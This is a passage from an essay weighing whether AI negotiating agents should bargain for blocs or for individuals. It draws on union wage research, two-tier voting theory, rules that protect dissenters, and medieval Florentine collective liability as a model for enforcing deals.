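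*Collective Bargaining, Unions, and the Wage Structure* (Jäger, Naidu and Schoefer, 2025), a survey of the research, shows that bargaining systems vary a great deal. In the United States, a union usually bargains with a single workplace, and union contracts cover about 12 percent of workers. In France, only about 11 percent of workers belong to a union, but the government extends agreements to almost all workers. Across the European and North American countries the survey compares, wages are more equal where collective agreements cover more people.

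Using data on individual workers, Freeman (1980), in *Unionism and the Dispersion of Wages*, found that American unions reduced pay inequality among the workers they represented by more than they increased it between those workers and everyone else. Card, Lemieux and Riddell (2020), in *Unions and Wage Inequality*, found that unions in the United States and Canada now reduce inequality more among public employees than in private firms.

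Good American data on who belonged to a union went back only to 1973, so Farber, Herbst and colleagues (2021), in *Unions and Inequality over the Twentieth Century*, collected old opinion polls, mostly by Gallup, with about 980,000 responses dating back to 1936. Union households consistently earned roughly 11 to 22 percent more than similar non-union households. To estimate the effect on inequality, the researchers used two events that raised membership: the legalisation of unions in 1935 and government protection of unions in war industries during the Second World War. They concluded that unions explain a significant share of the sharp fall in inequality between the mid-1930s and the late 1940s. The wartime estimate assumes that military orders narrowed pay mainly through unions, but war production may also have raised low wages directly by making workers scarce.

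### Did the union narrow the gaps, or were its members already alike?

If a union represents only bus drivers, their pay will be more equal than pay at a company that employs drivers, engineers and lawyers, but mostly because they do the same job rather than because of the union. Economists call this *selection*. It can also happen when the best-paid workers avoid unions, leaving members who earn similar amounts.

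When American union membership peaked in the mid-20th century, union households were much less educated than others and less likely to be white. Today members differ much less from non-members. If union households earned more only because of who joined, their pay advantage should have changed as the membership did, but it stayed within the same range.

Jäger and colleagues tried to separate the two effects. They estimated what each covered worker would have earned without a collective agreement, using the pay of uncovered workers of the same gender, education and experience. They then compared this estimate with actual pay:

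log of pay under an agreement = β + (1 − κ) × log of estimated pay without one

All pay is measured relative to a worker a quarter of the way up the pay scale, so β is what that worker gains from an agreement. κ measures *compression*. If κ is zero, everyone gains the same percentage, and the closer it is to one, the less education and experience affect pay under an agreement. The estimates of β and κ are 0.232 and 0.210 for the United States, and 0.158 and 0.024 for Germany.

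Suppose two workers would earn 2,000 and 4,000 euros a month without an agreement, and the lower-paid one is a quarter of the way up the scale.

| | Lower-paid worker | Higher-paid worker | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| No agreement | 2,000 | 4,000 | 2.00 |
| American union contract | 2,522 | 4,361 | 1.73 |
| German collective agreement | 2,342 | 4,607 | 1.97 |

The American contract raises the lower-paid worker's wage by 26 percent and the higher-paid worker's by 9 percent. On these estimates, American contracts lower pay only for people whose education and experience would put them in about the top 2 percent. The German agreement raises both wages by similar percentages, so collective bargaining doesn't always make pay much more equal. Jäger and colleagues stress that selection may still affect these numbers, because the method can't detect differences in ability between people with the same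 education and experience.

An agreement that covers only some people also opens a gap between them and everyone else. In this model, that gap adds most to inequality when half of all workers are covered, and it disappears when everybody or nobody is. In the American sample, unions covered 9 percent of private-sector workers. Removing the unions would hardly change inequality, but covering everyone would reduce the variance of predicted log pay by 38 percent. If blocs win more for their members than individuals can win alone, outcomes could therefore be more unequal when half the population bargains through blocs than when everybody or nobody does.

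These direct effects explain little of the pattern across countries. Jäger and colleagues estimated that if nobody had a collective agreement, countries that now have wide coverage would still have more equal wages than countries with little. Wide coverage and equal pay may have a shared cause, such as a country's political parties or a strong welfare state. Agreements may also have *spillovers*, changing the pay of people they don't cover, as when an employer raises wages to keep a union out.

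Farber and colleagues' estimates suggest that unions have large spillovers on nonmembers' pay. For the same rise in union membership, they estimate that the Gini coefficient, a measure of inequality between 0 and 1, falls by 0.03 in total, but by only 0.005 through members' own pay. A group agent might similarly improve the terms that people outside the group get. For example, a developer who fears that the homeowners in a street will form a bloc may offer each of them more. But Jäger and colleagues consider the evidence on spillovers weak and call for better studies.

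### When the way of bargaining changes

Comparisons are more convincing when the bargaining system itself changes. Denmark moved from national wage agreements to industry-level ones in 1987, and individual firms gained a larger role in 1993. Dahl, le Maire and Munch (2013), in *Wage Dispersion and Decentralization of Wage Bargaining*, followed individual workers through this period. Workers under firm-level bargaining earned more than those under industry-level agreements, and their pay rose more with skill.

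An earlier version of the Danish study also found that wages were more spread out under firm-level bargaining. But the differences between the systems became much smaller after the researchers controlled for lasting, unrecorded traits of workers, so a good part of those differences came from which workers were in each system. Firm-level bargaining can still be collective, so Denmark is better evidence for comparing large blocs with small ones than for comparing blocs with individuals.

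Wisconsin provides a more direct test of individual bargaining. School districts there used to pay teachers on union-negotiated schedules based on factors such as seniority and academic degrees. In 2011 a state law, Act 10, limited the unions to bargaining over base pay, and districts could then set individual salaries without union consent. Existing agreements expired at different times in different districts, and Biasi and Sarsons (2022), in *Flexible Wages, Bargaining, and the Gender Gap*, used this timing to separate the effect of flexible pay from other changes in teachers' pay.

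Flexible pay lowered women's salaries relative to those of men with the same credentials. Five years after the agreements expired, men earned about 1 percent more than women with similar experience and skills. The gap was larger among younger teachers and smaller where the principal or superintendent was a woman. Survey answers suggested that the gap arose partly because women were less likely to negotiate, especially with a man.

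The one percent gap is small, and besides changing who negotiates pay, Act 10 weakened the unions and aimed to cut public spending. But after Act 10, teachers who disliked haggling lost pay because of it, which they hadn't under the old schedules.

Caldwell, Haegele and Heining (2025), in *Bargaining and Inequality in the Labor Market*, found larger gaps in Germany. They surveyed 772 firms about how pay was set and linked the answers to official employment records and a survey of nearly 10,000 workers. They counted a firm as bargaining if it was willing to pay people in the same position differently even when it thought them equally productive. About 78 percent of the workers at these firms had jobs where this could happen. The typical firm could adjust pay by 3 percent for people starting their careers, 7 percent for experienced staff and 13 percent for managers.

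At firms that bargained with workers individually, women earned 4 to 5 percentage points less than men in the same occupation and workplace, while at firms that didn't, there was no gap. Women asked for less and got less, both when they were hired and later. Workers with better options elsewhere asked for more and got more, and these options explained differences in bargaining behaviour better than willingness to take risks did. Women had worse options than men in the same occupation, but that explained only part of the difference.

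Firms that bargained didn't pay higher wages on average, which suggests that individual bargaining mainly affected who got the money. However, nobody assigned firms to bargain or not, and only about 7 percent of the workers invited to the survey were in the main sample. Women and men in the same occupation may also have differed in ways the records missed, although the gap remained after Caldwell and colleagues accounted for working hours.

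### How one raise affects everyone else

People who bargain separately with the same employer affect one another's deals. Suppose a firm has twenty engineers on the same pay. One of them has a better offer elsewhere and will leave unless the firm gives them a $5,000 raise. Losing that engineer would cost the firm $12,000. The other nineteen have no such offer, but would insist on the same raise if they heard about it. If the raise stays secret, the firm saves $7,000 by agreeing to it. If everyone will find out, agreeing costs $100,000, and the firm does better to let the engineer leave.

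Employers can therefore use pay transparency as a reason to refuse raises. As Cullen and Pakzad-Hurson explain in a summary for Microeconomic Insights, a firm can credibly commit to paying less if raising one worker's pay would mean raising everyone else's. Their paper, *Equilibrium Effects of Pay Transparency* (Cullen and Pakzad-Hurson, 2021), tested the idea with laws in American states that protect workers' right to ask what their colleagues earn. After states adopted the laws, wages fell by about 2 percent overall, but by less where workers had little individual bargaining power, as they do under a union contract. The theory predicts this pattern, so the fall is less likely to have come from something else that happened in the same states.

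In their theory, pay also becomes more equal but lower on average as it becomes more open. This trade-off could be much stronger for personal agents, because they could compare every offer within seconds. If a developer pays one homeowner $20,000 above the going rate, the other owners' agents will ask for it too, so the developer will be slower to make such offers. People who share information but still bargain separately may therefore end up with equal but rather poor deals. A group agent avoids this problem because its deal already covers everyone, so the other side can't refuse a better offer by citing the cost of matching it for others.

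### Who pays for a common rate

Workers who could earn more by bargaining alone are the most likely to lose from a common pay scale, and some of them leave. Jäger and colleagues describe Frandsen's research on American workplaces where votes on forming a union were close. Payroll and employment fell after the union won, largely because older and higher-paid employees left more often. In Sweden, high earners who resented narrowing pay gaps joined more militant unions that wanted to restore the old differences, and in 1983 the metal industry broke away with a separate agreement.

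Common scales can also reduce effort and send good workers elsewhere. *Wisconsin’s Act 10, Flexible Pay, and the Impact on Teacher Labor Markets* (Biasi, Education Next, 2023) reports that test scores rose in the districts that adopted flexible pay. Effective teachers moved to these districts from those that had kept seniority schedules, and teachers also worked harder. The same reform helped pupils and widened the pay gap between men and women. But the gain for the whole state was probably smaller than in the flexible districts, because some of their best new teachers came from other Wisconsin schools.

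Low-paid workers lose if the common rate is more than an employer will pay for their work. Portugal extended industry agreements almost automatically to firms that hadn't signed them, until it froze the practice during the 2011 debt crisis. Economists compared agreements extended shortly before the freeze with ones that just missed being extended. Extension raised pay at the bottom of the scale but reduced employment there. The effect on jobs may have been unusually large because Portugal was in a deep recession. In Italy, national agreements generally set the same minimum pay for a job in rich and poor regions, which seems to make pay more equal between regions but distort employment.

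Besides reducing inequality, wage compression can encourage employers to train workers. An employer who trains a worker loses the investment if a rival then hires that worker for more money. When a common pay scale limits the raise a trained worker could get elsewhere, the worker is less likely to leave, so the employer has more reason to provide training. Acemoglu and Pischke supported this argument with evidence from Germany.

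The gains also depend on whom the union's leaders listen to. In Brazil, the largest union federation required equal representation of women in its leadership. Its later agreements included more clauses that helped women, and employers kept more female workers, with no measurable harm to men. In Norway, union membership did little for immigrants, which widened the gap between them and native-born workers. In France, firms paid more where moderate unions represented the staff and less where radical unions did. A common contract can therefore favour some members heavily, and tougher representatives don't always win higher pay.

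Many European countries reduce the cost of collective bargaining to high earners by letting employers pay more than the agreed rate but not less. In data from Germany, Italy, Norway, Portugal and Spain, the median worker earned between 13 and 78 percent above this floor, depending on the country and industry. The floor protects people who bargain badly while leaving others free to ask for more.

A wage floor protects workers less than it appears to. In Portugal, only about half of an increase in the floor reached workers' pay, because employers let the amount they paid above the floor shrink. Workers can also still bargain individually for pay above the floor. Of the German firms that Caldwell and colleagues surveyed, 41 percent had staff under collective agreements, and the law still let those firms pay some people more than others.

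### From wages to values

Wage research is a better guide to what happens inside a bloc than to how much a bloc wins. An employer can often replace one worker with another, and in the example of one employer and two workers, a union gained when the workers were replaceable. A value community may face several rival communities, and a deal may need the consent of all of them. Nobody can replace the Preservers with others who would accept less. The 11 to 22 percent gains of American union households are therefore no reason to expect a group agent to win more from the Settlers than individual agents would, and the joint-bargaining paradox suggests that it could win less.

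Compression is more likely to carry over to community agents, because it comes partly from a group's internal politics. Union leaders need the support of a majority, so unions tend to compress pay towards the median member. A community whose members vote on their agent's instructions would face the same pressure.

The consequences may be harsher when members disagree about values. Pay can move towards the median a few euros at a time, and the higher-paid worker in the table still gained 9 percent. But four of the six Preservers reject any settlement on wild land, so an agent that follows the median Preserver will refuse every village, and the two moderates will get none of what they wanted.

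A floor with individual deals above it would help only in some cases. Suppose the Preservers' group agent secures wild land in six valleys, and members' personal agents may bargain for improvements. With wages, everyone can tell whether a deal is better than the floor, because more money is better. But the strict Preservers and the moderates would disagree about whether five wild valleys and a sixth with a few villages are better than six wild ones.

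A deal that one member likes can also harm the others, whereas a colleague's bonus usually doesn't. The European model therefore suits things that members hold separately, such as their own plots or compensation for noise, much better than land they all want to keep wild.

AI agents would remove one cause of the gaps that Biasi and Sarsons found, because an agent isn't embarrassed to ask for a raise and can ask a man as easily as a woman. They would do less about differences in people's fallback options, which mattered more in the German data than willingness to take risks.

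Agents may also carry old inequalities into new deals. Most negotiations in the German survey began with the worker naming an expected salary, and 44 percent of firms said that differences in their opening offers mattered at least as much as the haggling. Where firms bargained, workers who came from high-paying employers also earned more than colleagues in the same occupation. An agent that bases its opening figure on its owner's previous pay would repeat that pattern. Similarly, an agent bargaining over values might ask for little because its owner's community has never had much.

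A common scale also lets people check their outcomes, an advantage that smarter negotiators don't provide. Teachers on a published schedule can check whether they received the right salary, whereas the employees in Project Deal couldn't reliably tell which agent had served them better. Members of a community with a single agreement would at least know that no other member had got better terms, but not whether a stronger agent could have won more for all of them.

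## How do dissenters fare inside a bloc and outside it?

The two moderate Preservers are a minority in their own community, while the four Settlers are a small community facing a larger one. Giving each community a single agent helps the Settlers and hurts the moderates. If each community counts as one party, Nash's rule gives the Settlers half the land instead of the four tenths they would get with personal agents. But the strict Preservers outvote the moderates four to two on their agent's instructions, so nobody offers the Settlers the few villages that the moderates would accept.

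Zucker (2022), in *Between Intra-Group Vulnerability and Inter-Group Vulnerability*, describes a long debate among political theorists. Defenders of multiculturalism stress inequality between a dominant culture and minority cultures, while critics stress inequality within minority cultures, especially for women and girls. Zucker thinks this looks like a choice between two evils only because scholars have overlooked how the state helps make some members of a group vulnerable. A platform for AI bargaining would play a similar role, since its rules would decide whether a bloc's members could deal with outsiders at all.

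### The moderates make their own offer

Suppose all ten people care about how the whole area is used, not just their own plots. A moderate considers land with a few villages 80 percent as good as wild land, a Settler considers it 70 percent as good as fully settled land, and a strict Preserver considers it worthless.

With personal agents, each person controls a tenth of the land, so the moderates and the Settlers can trade without anyone else's permission. The moderates allow villages on their two tenths, and in return the Settlers leave one of their four tenths wild. The scores below run from 0 to 100, where 100 means all the land is used exactly as the person wants.

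| | Fully wild | A few villages | Fully settled | Each strict Preserver | Each moderate | Each Settler |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Personal agents, no side deal | 60% | 0% | 40% | 60 | 60 | 40 |
| Personal agents, side deal | 50% | 20% | 30% | 50 | 66 | 44 |
| One agent per community | 50% | 0% | 50% | 50 | 50 | 50 |

The moderates do best when they can make the side deal, but each strict Preserver then loses 10 points. A group agent helps the strict Preservers only if the platform weights communities by size, because the Preservers' agent can then hold on to 60 percent of the land and keep all of it wild. Otherwise, merging loses them as much wild land as the side deal does.

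The strict Preservers could also try to outbid the Settlers. Together they lose 40 points from the side deal, while the other six people gain only 28. If a point is worth the same amount of money to everyone, the strict Preservers can afford to pay the moderates to turn the Settlers down. Four people might raise the money, but a group of four million would have a free-riding problem. Some strict Preservers might also refuse on principle to pay people for leaving land alone.

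### How a minority can win in two stages

If the ten people vote on whether to allow a few villages on wild land, the plan passes six to four, with the two moderates and the four Settlers in favour. But if each community first settles its own position and both must consent, the Preservers' agent has to refuse because its community voted four to two against the plan, so four people block something that six wanted.

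The same thing can happen when no community has a veto. The philosopher John Stuart Mill pointed out in 1861 that a government chosen in stages may represent only "a majority of the majority". *Which Majority Should Rule?* (Wodak 2024) illustrates this with 55 voters in five districts of eleven. Blue gets every vote in two districts, and Red wins each of the other three by six votes to five. Red therefore wins most of the districts with 18 votes to Blue's 37.

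In a large population, a cause can win a two-stage vote with just over a quarter of the votes. If 1,001 communities have 1,001 members each, it needs 501 votes in each of 501 communities, or 251,001 of about a million votes. A third stage, in which communities vote within federations and federations vote in a world council, lowers the share to about an eighth.

The side with fewer votes has won in real elections and referendums. Wodak mentions the American presidential elections of 2000 and 2016, and five of 45 Australian referendums in which most voters said yes but the proposal failed because it didn't win in a majority of the states. In Belize's 1993 election, one party got 51.2 percent of the vote, but the other won 16 of the 29 seats.

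The size of the communities matters too. *Minimizing the threat of a positive majority deficit in two-tier voting systems* (Beisbart and Bovens, 2013) measures how many fewer people get their way, on average, in two-stage voting than in a single vote. When communities are equal in size, this shortfall is greatest if each has about as many members as the square root of the population, or about a thousand in a population of a million. In that example, the shortfall would average only about 80 people if everybody voted by tossing a coin. The danger comes from how people with the same opinion are spread across communities. Strict Preservers have far more influence than their numbers would give them in a single vote if they hold narrow majorities in many communities and are absent from the rest.

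A group agent can avoid this problem by passing on its members' vote count instead of only the majority's position. Wodak describes a rule that gives more weight to districts with bigger margins. In the example with 55 voters, Blue's two districts get a weight of 1.7 each and Red's three get 0.55 each, so Blue wins by 3.4 to 1.65. Wodak argues that if the majority should rule, it should be the majority of all voters. Personal agents that reported to a single hub would automatically give the win to that majority.

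But a vote count doesn't measure how strongly people feel. Six people out of ten favour the moderates' side deal, although the other four lose more from it than the six gain. To protect people like these four, a group has to require more than a simple majority, which makes decisions harder to reach.

### How much agreement should a group require?

The economists James Buchanan and Gordon Tullock analysed this trade-off in *The Calculus of Consent*, their 1962 book about how rational people would choose a constitution. In its chapter *A Generalized Economic Theory of Constitutions*, a person who doesn't know which decisions the group will face looks for the voting rule that minimises the sum of two kinds of expected cost.

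*External costs* are the harm that other people's decisions do to a person. They are highest when any one member can act for the whole group. For example, if any resident could order road repairs at the town's expense, everyone would have their own street repaired and the town would spend far too much on roads. These costs fall as more people have to agree, and reach zero when everyone must agree, since nobody will consent to be harmed.

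*Decision-making costs* are the time and effort it takes to reach agreement. They rise slowly at first as more people must agree, because if one person asks for too much, the others can seek somebody else's agreement instead. Near unanimity they rise steeply, because every member can hold out for more.

Agents make talking easier, but they don't remove the reason to hold out. The invented figures below split decision-making costs into talking and holding out, and assume that agents reduce the talking part to 1 under every rule.

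| Share who must agree | Harm from unwanted decisions | Talking, without agents | Holding out | Total without agents | Total with agents |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 51% | 24 | 20 | 0 | 44 | 25 |
| 67% | 11 | 36 | 1 | 48 | 13 |
| 80% | 4 | 50 | 3 | 57 | 8 |
| 90% | 2 | 65 | 10 | 77 | 13 |
| 100% | 0 | 80 | 100 | 180 | 101 |

Without agents, this group does best with a simple majority. With agents, it does best when four fifths of its members must agree, so cheap agents help dissenters. Unanimity is still a bad choice, because nearly all of its remaining drawbacks come from members holding out.

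Requiring slightly less than unanimity helps a lot. In *The Costs of Decision-Making*, a later chapter, Buchanan and Tullock describe a rule in some American towns that let the owners of a fifth of the nearby property block a zoning change. A stubborn owner who was offered compensation had reason to accept it, since there might not be enough other objectors to block the change. Similarly, if five of the six Preservers must approve a deal, the two moderates can block it together but neither can alone. Sethi and Yoo found that groups with a higher threshold also tend to divide their winnings more equally.

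A community can use different voting rules for different decisions. Buchanan and Tullock expect people to insist on near-unanimity when a decision could take away their property or other basic rights, and to accept less for ordinary public business. A congregation might let a simple majority choose its negotiating software but require nine tenths of its members to approve giving up a shrine.

Buchanan and Tullock argue that members who are much alike agree easily but have little to fear from one another's votes. Members who differ sharply want the protection of near-unanimity but find it hardest to reach. Buchanan and Tullock would therefore leave more decisions in divided communities to private arrangements. For value communities, that would mean leaving more of the bargaining to personal agents.

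### Bans and ransoms

Forethought worries that if too few people have to agree, a majority could ban things that it doesn't much value but a minority values highly. Its example is MDMA and psychedelics, which most rich countries prohibit people from distributing, although a minority values them highly and they are arguably not very harmful to society. A bloc's majority could do the same to the bloc's own minority. The Preservers' agent might win another valley by agreeing to a ban on camping, which most members never do but a few care about deeply.

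Trade can sometimes prevent this. Suppose a camping ban would be worth $5 to each of seven members of a ten-person community and would do $50 of harm to each of the other three. The ban would pass by seven votes to three and do $150 of harm for $35 of benefit. But the campers could pay two members of the majority $10 each to switch sides, which would tie the vote. Buchanan and Tullock's chapter *Simple Majority Voting* describes the same kind of trade made with votes instead of money. A minority that cares enough gives up its votes on other issues to win over the least committed members of the majority, although the more committed members may make a counteroffer. Forethought hopes for similar trades on a much larger scale. If most people care little about the welfare of digital beings and improving it would cost little, the few who do care could pay the others to treat those beings better.

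The campers still pay for something they already had. A majority that notices this may start proposing bans just to collect the payments, which would be a kind of extortion. Rights that no vote can remove would stop this, but the bloc would then have fewer concessions to offer outsiders.

Krier worries about the opposite problem, that better coordination could let minorities "hold majorities hostage" and paralyse decisions. Krier suggests taxing people on the prices they name and reducing the voting weight of those who keep naming extreme prices. Residents who would gain from a project could also bargain directly with the holdouts, since the residents' agents would show them what they lose if the project is blocked.

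It is hard to distinguish a holdout from a dissenter under these remedies. An owner who asks $10 million for a view worth $10,000 to them and a believer who will not give up a shrine at any price both look unreasonable if a platform has only their bids to go on. Reducing the believer's voting weight would punish the person whom the right to refuse is meant to protect. One way to separate the two is to let people who refuse a deal on grounds of conscience keep their veto only if they give up any payment from it. Someone who only wants a larger payment would then have no reason to refuse.

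### Leaving and speaking up

If people can move easily between communities, a majority can't harm them more than leaving would. Buchanan and Tullock make this point about local governments and add that easy movement limits haggling, since people who can leave waste less time on stubborn neighbours.

The political theorist Chandran Kukathas bases his theory on the freedom to leave a group. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's article on multiculturalism, he thinks there are no group rights, only individual rights to form associations and to leave them. He also thinks the state should neither support cultural groups nor try to reform them. He accepts that this means tolerating groups that deny medical care to children, arrange marriages by force and "bring up children unschooled and illiterate". Critics reply that a state that allows this has abandoned autonomy and equality.

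Susan Moller Okin argued in *Mistresses of Their Own Destiny* (2002) that many people can't in practice use the right to leave. Girls who get little schooling, marry early and grow up expecting to obey may have the most reason to leave but be the least able to. Many would rather stay in the community they love and be treated more fairly. Green (1994), in *Internal Minorities and their Rights*, argues that leaving a religion or culture is so painful that being free to leave can't excuse unjust treatment. Green also thinks that groups which claim rights against the majority owe the same consideration to their own minorities.

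The right to leave is worth more to some people than to others. The collection in which Kukathas (2013) published *Exit, freedom and gender* lists what it depends on, including the character of the group, the society outside it and the status of the person who wants to leave. In *The challenge of cultural diversity*, Fagan (2018) says the right of exit can help ease tensions between British politics, liberal theory and human rights law, but that its value is limited.

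Personal agents would remove only some of the obstacles. A member could withdraw from a bloc's negotiations in a second, perhaps without telling anyone, and still attend the same church. An agent could also help someone find work, housing and legal advice outside the bloc, but it couldn't replace a family that stops speaking to them. Someone who depends on relatives for a home, or whose relatives can read their messages, may not be free to instruct an agent honestly.

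Forcing a community to reform can also backfire. The political theorist Parekh, replying to Okin, argues that it is impractical and dangerous to require minority communities to end gender inequality before granting them group rights. Parekh describes Muslim girls in France and the Netherlands who freely chose to wear headscarves, partly to reassure conservative parents and partly to show white boys how they wished to be treated. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Cécile Laborde found that France's ban on headscarves in state schools encouraged some parents to move their daughters to religious schools, where they met fewer people with other views. A platform that refused to deal with any community whose internal rules it disliked might isolate dissenters in the same way.

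The economist Albert Hirschman argued in *Exit, Voice, and Loyalty* (1970) that members who can leave a group have more influence when they complain, because its leaders don't want to lose them. But if leaving is too easy, the members who care most may go first, and the group loses its best critics. If the two moderates leave the Preservers, the remaining four agree about everything, so nobody will argue for villages the next time the question comes up. Leaving helps the moderates on land, because the Settlers are keen to deal with them. It would do little for a member who wants the congregation to let women preach, since no outsider can offer her that.

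### Four rules that protect dissenters

A community that wants to have one agent and keep its dissenters could give them some protection in the agent's rules, though every such rule has some disadvantage for the bloc.

A *proportional mandate* requires the agent to pursue each faction's aims in proportion to its size. Mill recommended something similar for parliaments in the chapter *Of True and False Democracy*, which contrasts representing everyone with representing only the majority. Hoag and Hallett's book *Proportional Representation* describes an early version that a literary and scientific society in Birmingham tried in 1821. Each committee member was elected unanimously by his own group of voters, a majority of whom could recall him at any time. If the six Preservers chose a committee of three this way, the moderates would choose one member.

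Even with a seat on the committee, the moderates' representative could be outvoted by the other two members, who could instruct the agent to refuse every village. The mandate therefore has to divide the result as well as the seats. For instance, it could require the agent to keep two thirds of the Preservers' land strictly wild and offer villages on the rest. The strict Preservers would lose some wild land, as in the moderates' side deal, but perhaps less, because the Settlers could make two separate moderates compete with each other. A single agent could demand 13 percent of the land in return for the villages instead of 10, and the Settlers would still gain slightly. Proportional mandates don't work for decisions that can't be divided, such as whether to dam a river.

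An *opt-out* lets members stay in the bloc but decline a particular deal. For example, a moderate could refuse to be bound by a promise to keep out all villages. The main drawback is free-riding, because members who opt out of paying for the Preservers' campaign still enjoy the wild land. The bloc could let members opt out of a deal's terms but still charge them their share, or ask them to give the same amount to another cause, as some countries require conscientious objectors to do civilian work instead of military service. Opt-outs also make the bloc's consent less valuable to outsiders. A developer who needs every owner's agreement won't pay full price for a deal that some owners can decline.

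With a *split delegation*, the agent casts the community's votes in the same proportions as its members did. If the ten people vote on villages and the Preservers' agent casts all six votes against, the plan loses by six to four. If it casts four against and two in favour, the plan passes by six to four. Splitting the votes removes the two-stage effect, but it takes away the strict Preservers' veto, because the Settlers would need to please only the two moderates. Majorities therefore tend to resist splitting. Most American states, for example, give all their presidential electors to the candidate who wins the state.

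A *right to bargain alone* lets members' personal agents make their own deals while the group agent handles everything else. It protects dissenters best, because they don't need their opponents' approval or have to choose between their community and their interests. It also harms the bloc the most, because outsiders will make their best offers to the members who are easiest to satisfy, leaving the rest with a harder negotiation and fewer people to share the burden.

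The bloc could soften this by asking members to report an outside offer and give the others a few days to match it. In the example, the strict Preservers would have time to raise money for the moderates. But outsiders may not bother to work out a good offer if the bloc can match it, so a long matching period could leave the moderates with no offers.

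## Who checks and enforces the deals?

So far the ten people have kept every promise. In practice, a Settler may quietly build on land that a deal keeps wild, and somebody has to notice and respond. As long as checking individuals takes a lot of work, this need for enforcement is one of the best arguments for a group agent.

### Checking a total or checking each person

Some moral trades are easier to check when a whole community makes them. Nobody can easily check whether Paul, the meat-eater in Ord's example, has a steak in private. But if a whole town promises to eat less meat, its shops' sales records give a fair idea of whether it kept the promise. Similarly, if ten thousand farms along a river agree to halve the fertiliser that washes into it, checking every field would take many inspectors, but one sensor downstream can measure what all the farms release together.

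A sensor can measure the total fertiliser in a river but can't show whose it was, so the total is useful only if somebody is responsible for it. A group agent can sign a deal for the whole river, but the community then has to find the polluters itself or make everyone pay.

The equipment also has a fixed cost. A satellite system that costs $10 million a year would cost ten communities $1 million each, or ten million people $1 each. Personal agents can split this cost too if they all use the same system, so the designs differ in the cost of each additional check.

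In the following example the figures are invented, and both designs already have the shared system. An outside inspector charges $10 a year to check one person. Checking a community's total costs $50,000 a year, whatever its size. The community also spends $20,000 a year on its own discipline, plus an amount per member that starts at $3 and rises by $1 for every million members, because people in larger communities know less about one another. For n members, the yearly costs are:

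- personal agents: 10n
- group agent: 70,000 + 3n + n²/1,000,000

With 5,000 members, the personal agents cost $50,000 to check and the group agent costs about $85,000. With a million members, the personal agents cost $10 million and the group agent about $4.1 million. With ten million members, the group agent again costs more, at $130 million compared with $100 million for the personal agents.

| Cost of checking one person from outside | Sizes at which the group agent is cheaper |
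|---|---|
| $10 | about 10,000 to 7 million members |
| $4 | about 76,000 to 924,000 members |
| $3.50 | none |

AI will probably make outside checks cheaper, so a group agent will save money in fewer cases. It will also cut the community's own costs, but perhaps by less, since much of a community's advantage comes from what members already know about each other for free.

### One agent that everybody relies on

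Suppose each agent has a 1 percent chance each year of being corrupted by hackers, bribes or a faulty update. If one group agent represents a million Preservers, the whole bargain has a 1 percent chance of breaking each year. If each member has a personal agent and the agents fail independently, about 10,000 of them fail each year and the other 990,000 keep the deal. The average damage is the same, but most deals can survive losing 1 percent of their signatories. This advantage disappears if all the personal agents run on one model with the same flaw.

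A corrupted group agent can also hide the damage, because the members rely on it to tell them whether the other side is keeping its promises.

Medieval Florence tried to limit how much depended on one official. *The Empirical Method of Comparative and Historical Institutional Analysis*, by the economic historian Avner Greif, describes who could start a trade dispute with another city. Before 1250, the city's administrator and his council decided. By 1325, the administrator had to ask the commune for approval twice. Under a 1415 statute, the officials responsible for crafts and trade needed the consent of two other bodies. Greif thinks involving so many people made bribery difficult.

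A community could similarly run three separately built agents and require two of them to approve every step. If each has an independent 1 percent chance of corruption, the chance that at least two are corrupt is about 0.03 percent. Requiring all three to approve would cut the chance of a corrupt approval to one in a million, but a single corrupt agent could then block everything, and the chance that at least one is corrupt is about 3 percent.

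### How medieval cities answered for their merchants

Trade between European cities grew quickly in the three centuries before about 1350, although no impartial court had authority over merchants from all of them. A merchant from Pisa could borrow money in Florence and go home without repaying it, and Pisa's court favored Pisans. According to Greif, cities solved this problem with the *community responsibility system*, a form of *collective liability*, in which a whole group is held responsible for one member's breach.

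Suppose the Pisan borrows 100 florins, owes 10 more in interest, and doesn't repay. The lender complains to the Florentine court, which investigates and impounds the goods of every Pisan merchant in Florence. It then asks Pisa for the 110 florins plus the costs of the complaint and the investigation, say 115 in all. If Pisa's court agrees that the man defaulted, it pays the 115 and Florence releases the goods. Pisa's court then recovers the 115 and its own costs from him. If Pisa refuses, Florence keeps the goods and the two cities stop trading.

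Pisa will pay if the impounded goods and its future trade with Florence are worth more than the bill. Florence will return the goods if future trade is worth more to it than the goods are. In Greif's model, when both conditions hold, lenders can safely lend to strangers even though each court cares only about its own citizens.

The system worked even for an old merchant on his last journey. He had no future business to lose, but his city did, so it would punish him for cheating to protect its younger merchants.

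Many towns wrote the practice into law. By 1256, towns with about 65 percent of England's urban population had charters that allowed and regulated such seizures. Of the 44 surviving Florentine commercial treaties from the early twelfth century to 1300, 33 regulated them. If a neighbour lost goods because of someone's unpaid debt, the charters of Pontefract, Leeds and Great Yarmouth required the defaulter to compensate him or else lose his own property and leave the town. Greif also found court cases and letters in which officials acted on the threat, which the laws alone don't prove. Other arrangements may have supported this trade too, and how much each mattered is still unknown.

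Courts sometimes disagreed about the facts. In 1238 a woman named Beatrice claimed that the heirs of a Pisan, Ubaldo Viscount, owed her money. Pisa denied payment, and the Florentine court let her retaliate against the city. Greif counts 36 cases of disputes, confiscations or halted trade between Florence and as many as 25 other cities from 1280 to 1298.

His model suggests that some of these conflicts were unavoidable. Florentines could invent debts if Pisa paid every claim, and Pisa could deny real debts if Florence never retaliated. Each side therefore had to lose something whenever they disagreed, and trade could resume once the loss was large enough to discourage lying. Cities ended their retaliation after a while without insisting on full compensation. Two communities with group agents might likewise have to accept an occasional suspension of their deal, even if neither had cheated.

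The seizures harmed people who had nothing to do with the loans, including students in Bologna, who were asking for immunity as early as 1155.

The system also helped strangers identify each other. Merchants from one city travelled and lodged together and witnessed one another's contracts, so a lender could tell which city was responsible for a borrower's debt. A value community could similarly vouch that each agent belongs to a real member, which would help against the invented residents that Shahidi and colleagues fear.

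The choice of judge also mattered. Florence let only Florentines ask for seizures, while the courts of the Champagne fairs, Europe's main international fairs, heard disputes between any foreign merchants. Greif explains that the towns holding the fairs had no long-distance traders of their own, so other cities had nobody to retaliate against. A platform that judges disputes between AI agents would be safer for the same reason if its owner had no bargains of its own at stake.

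### Why growth undid the system

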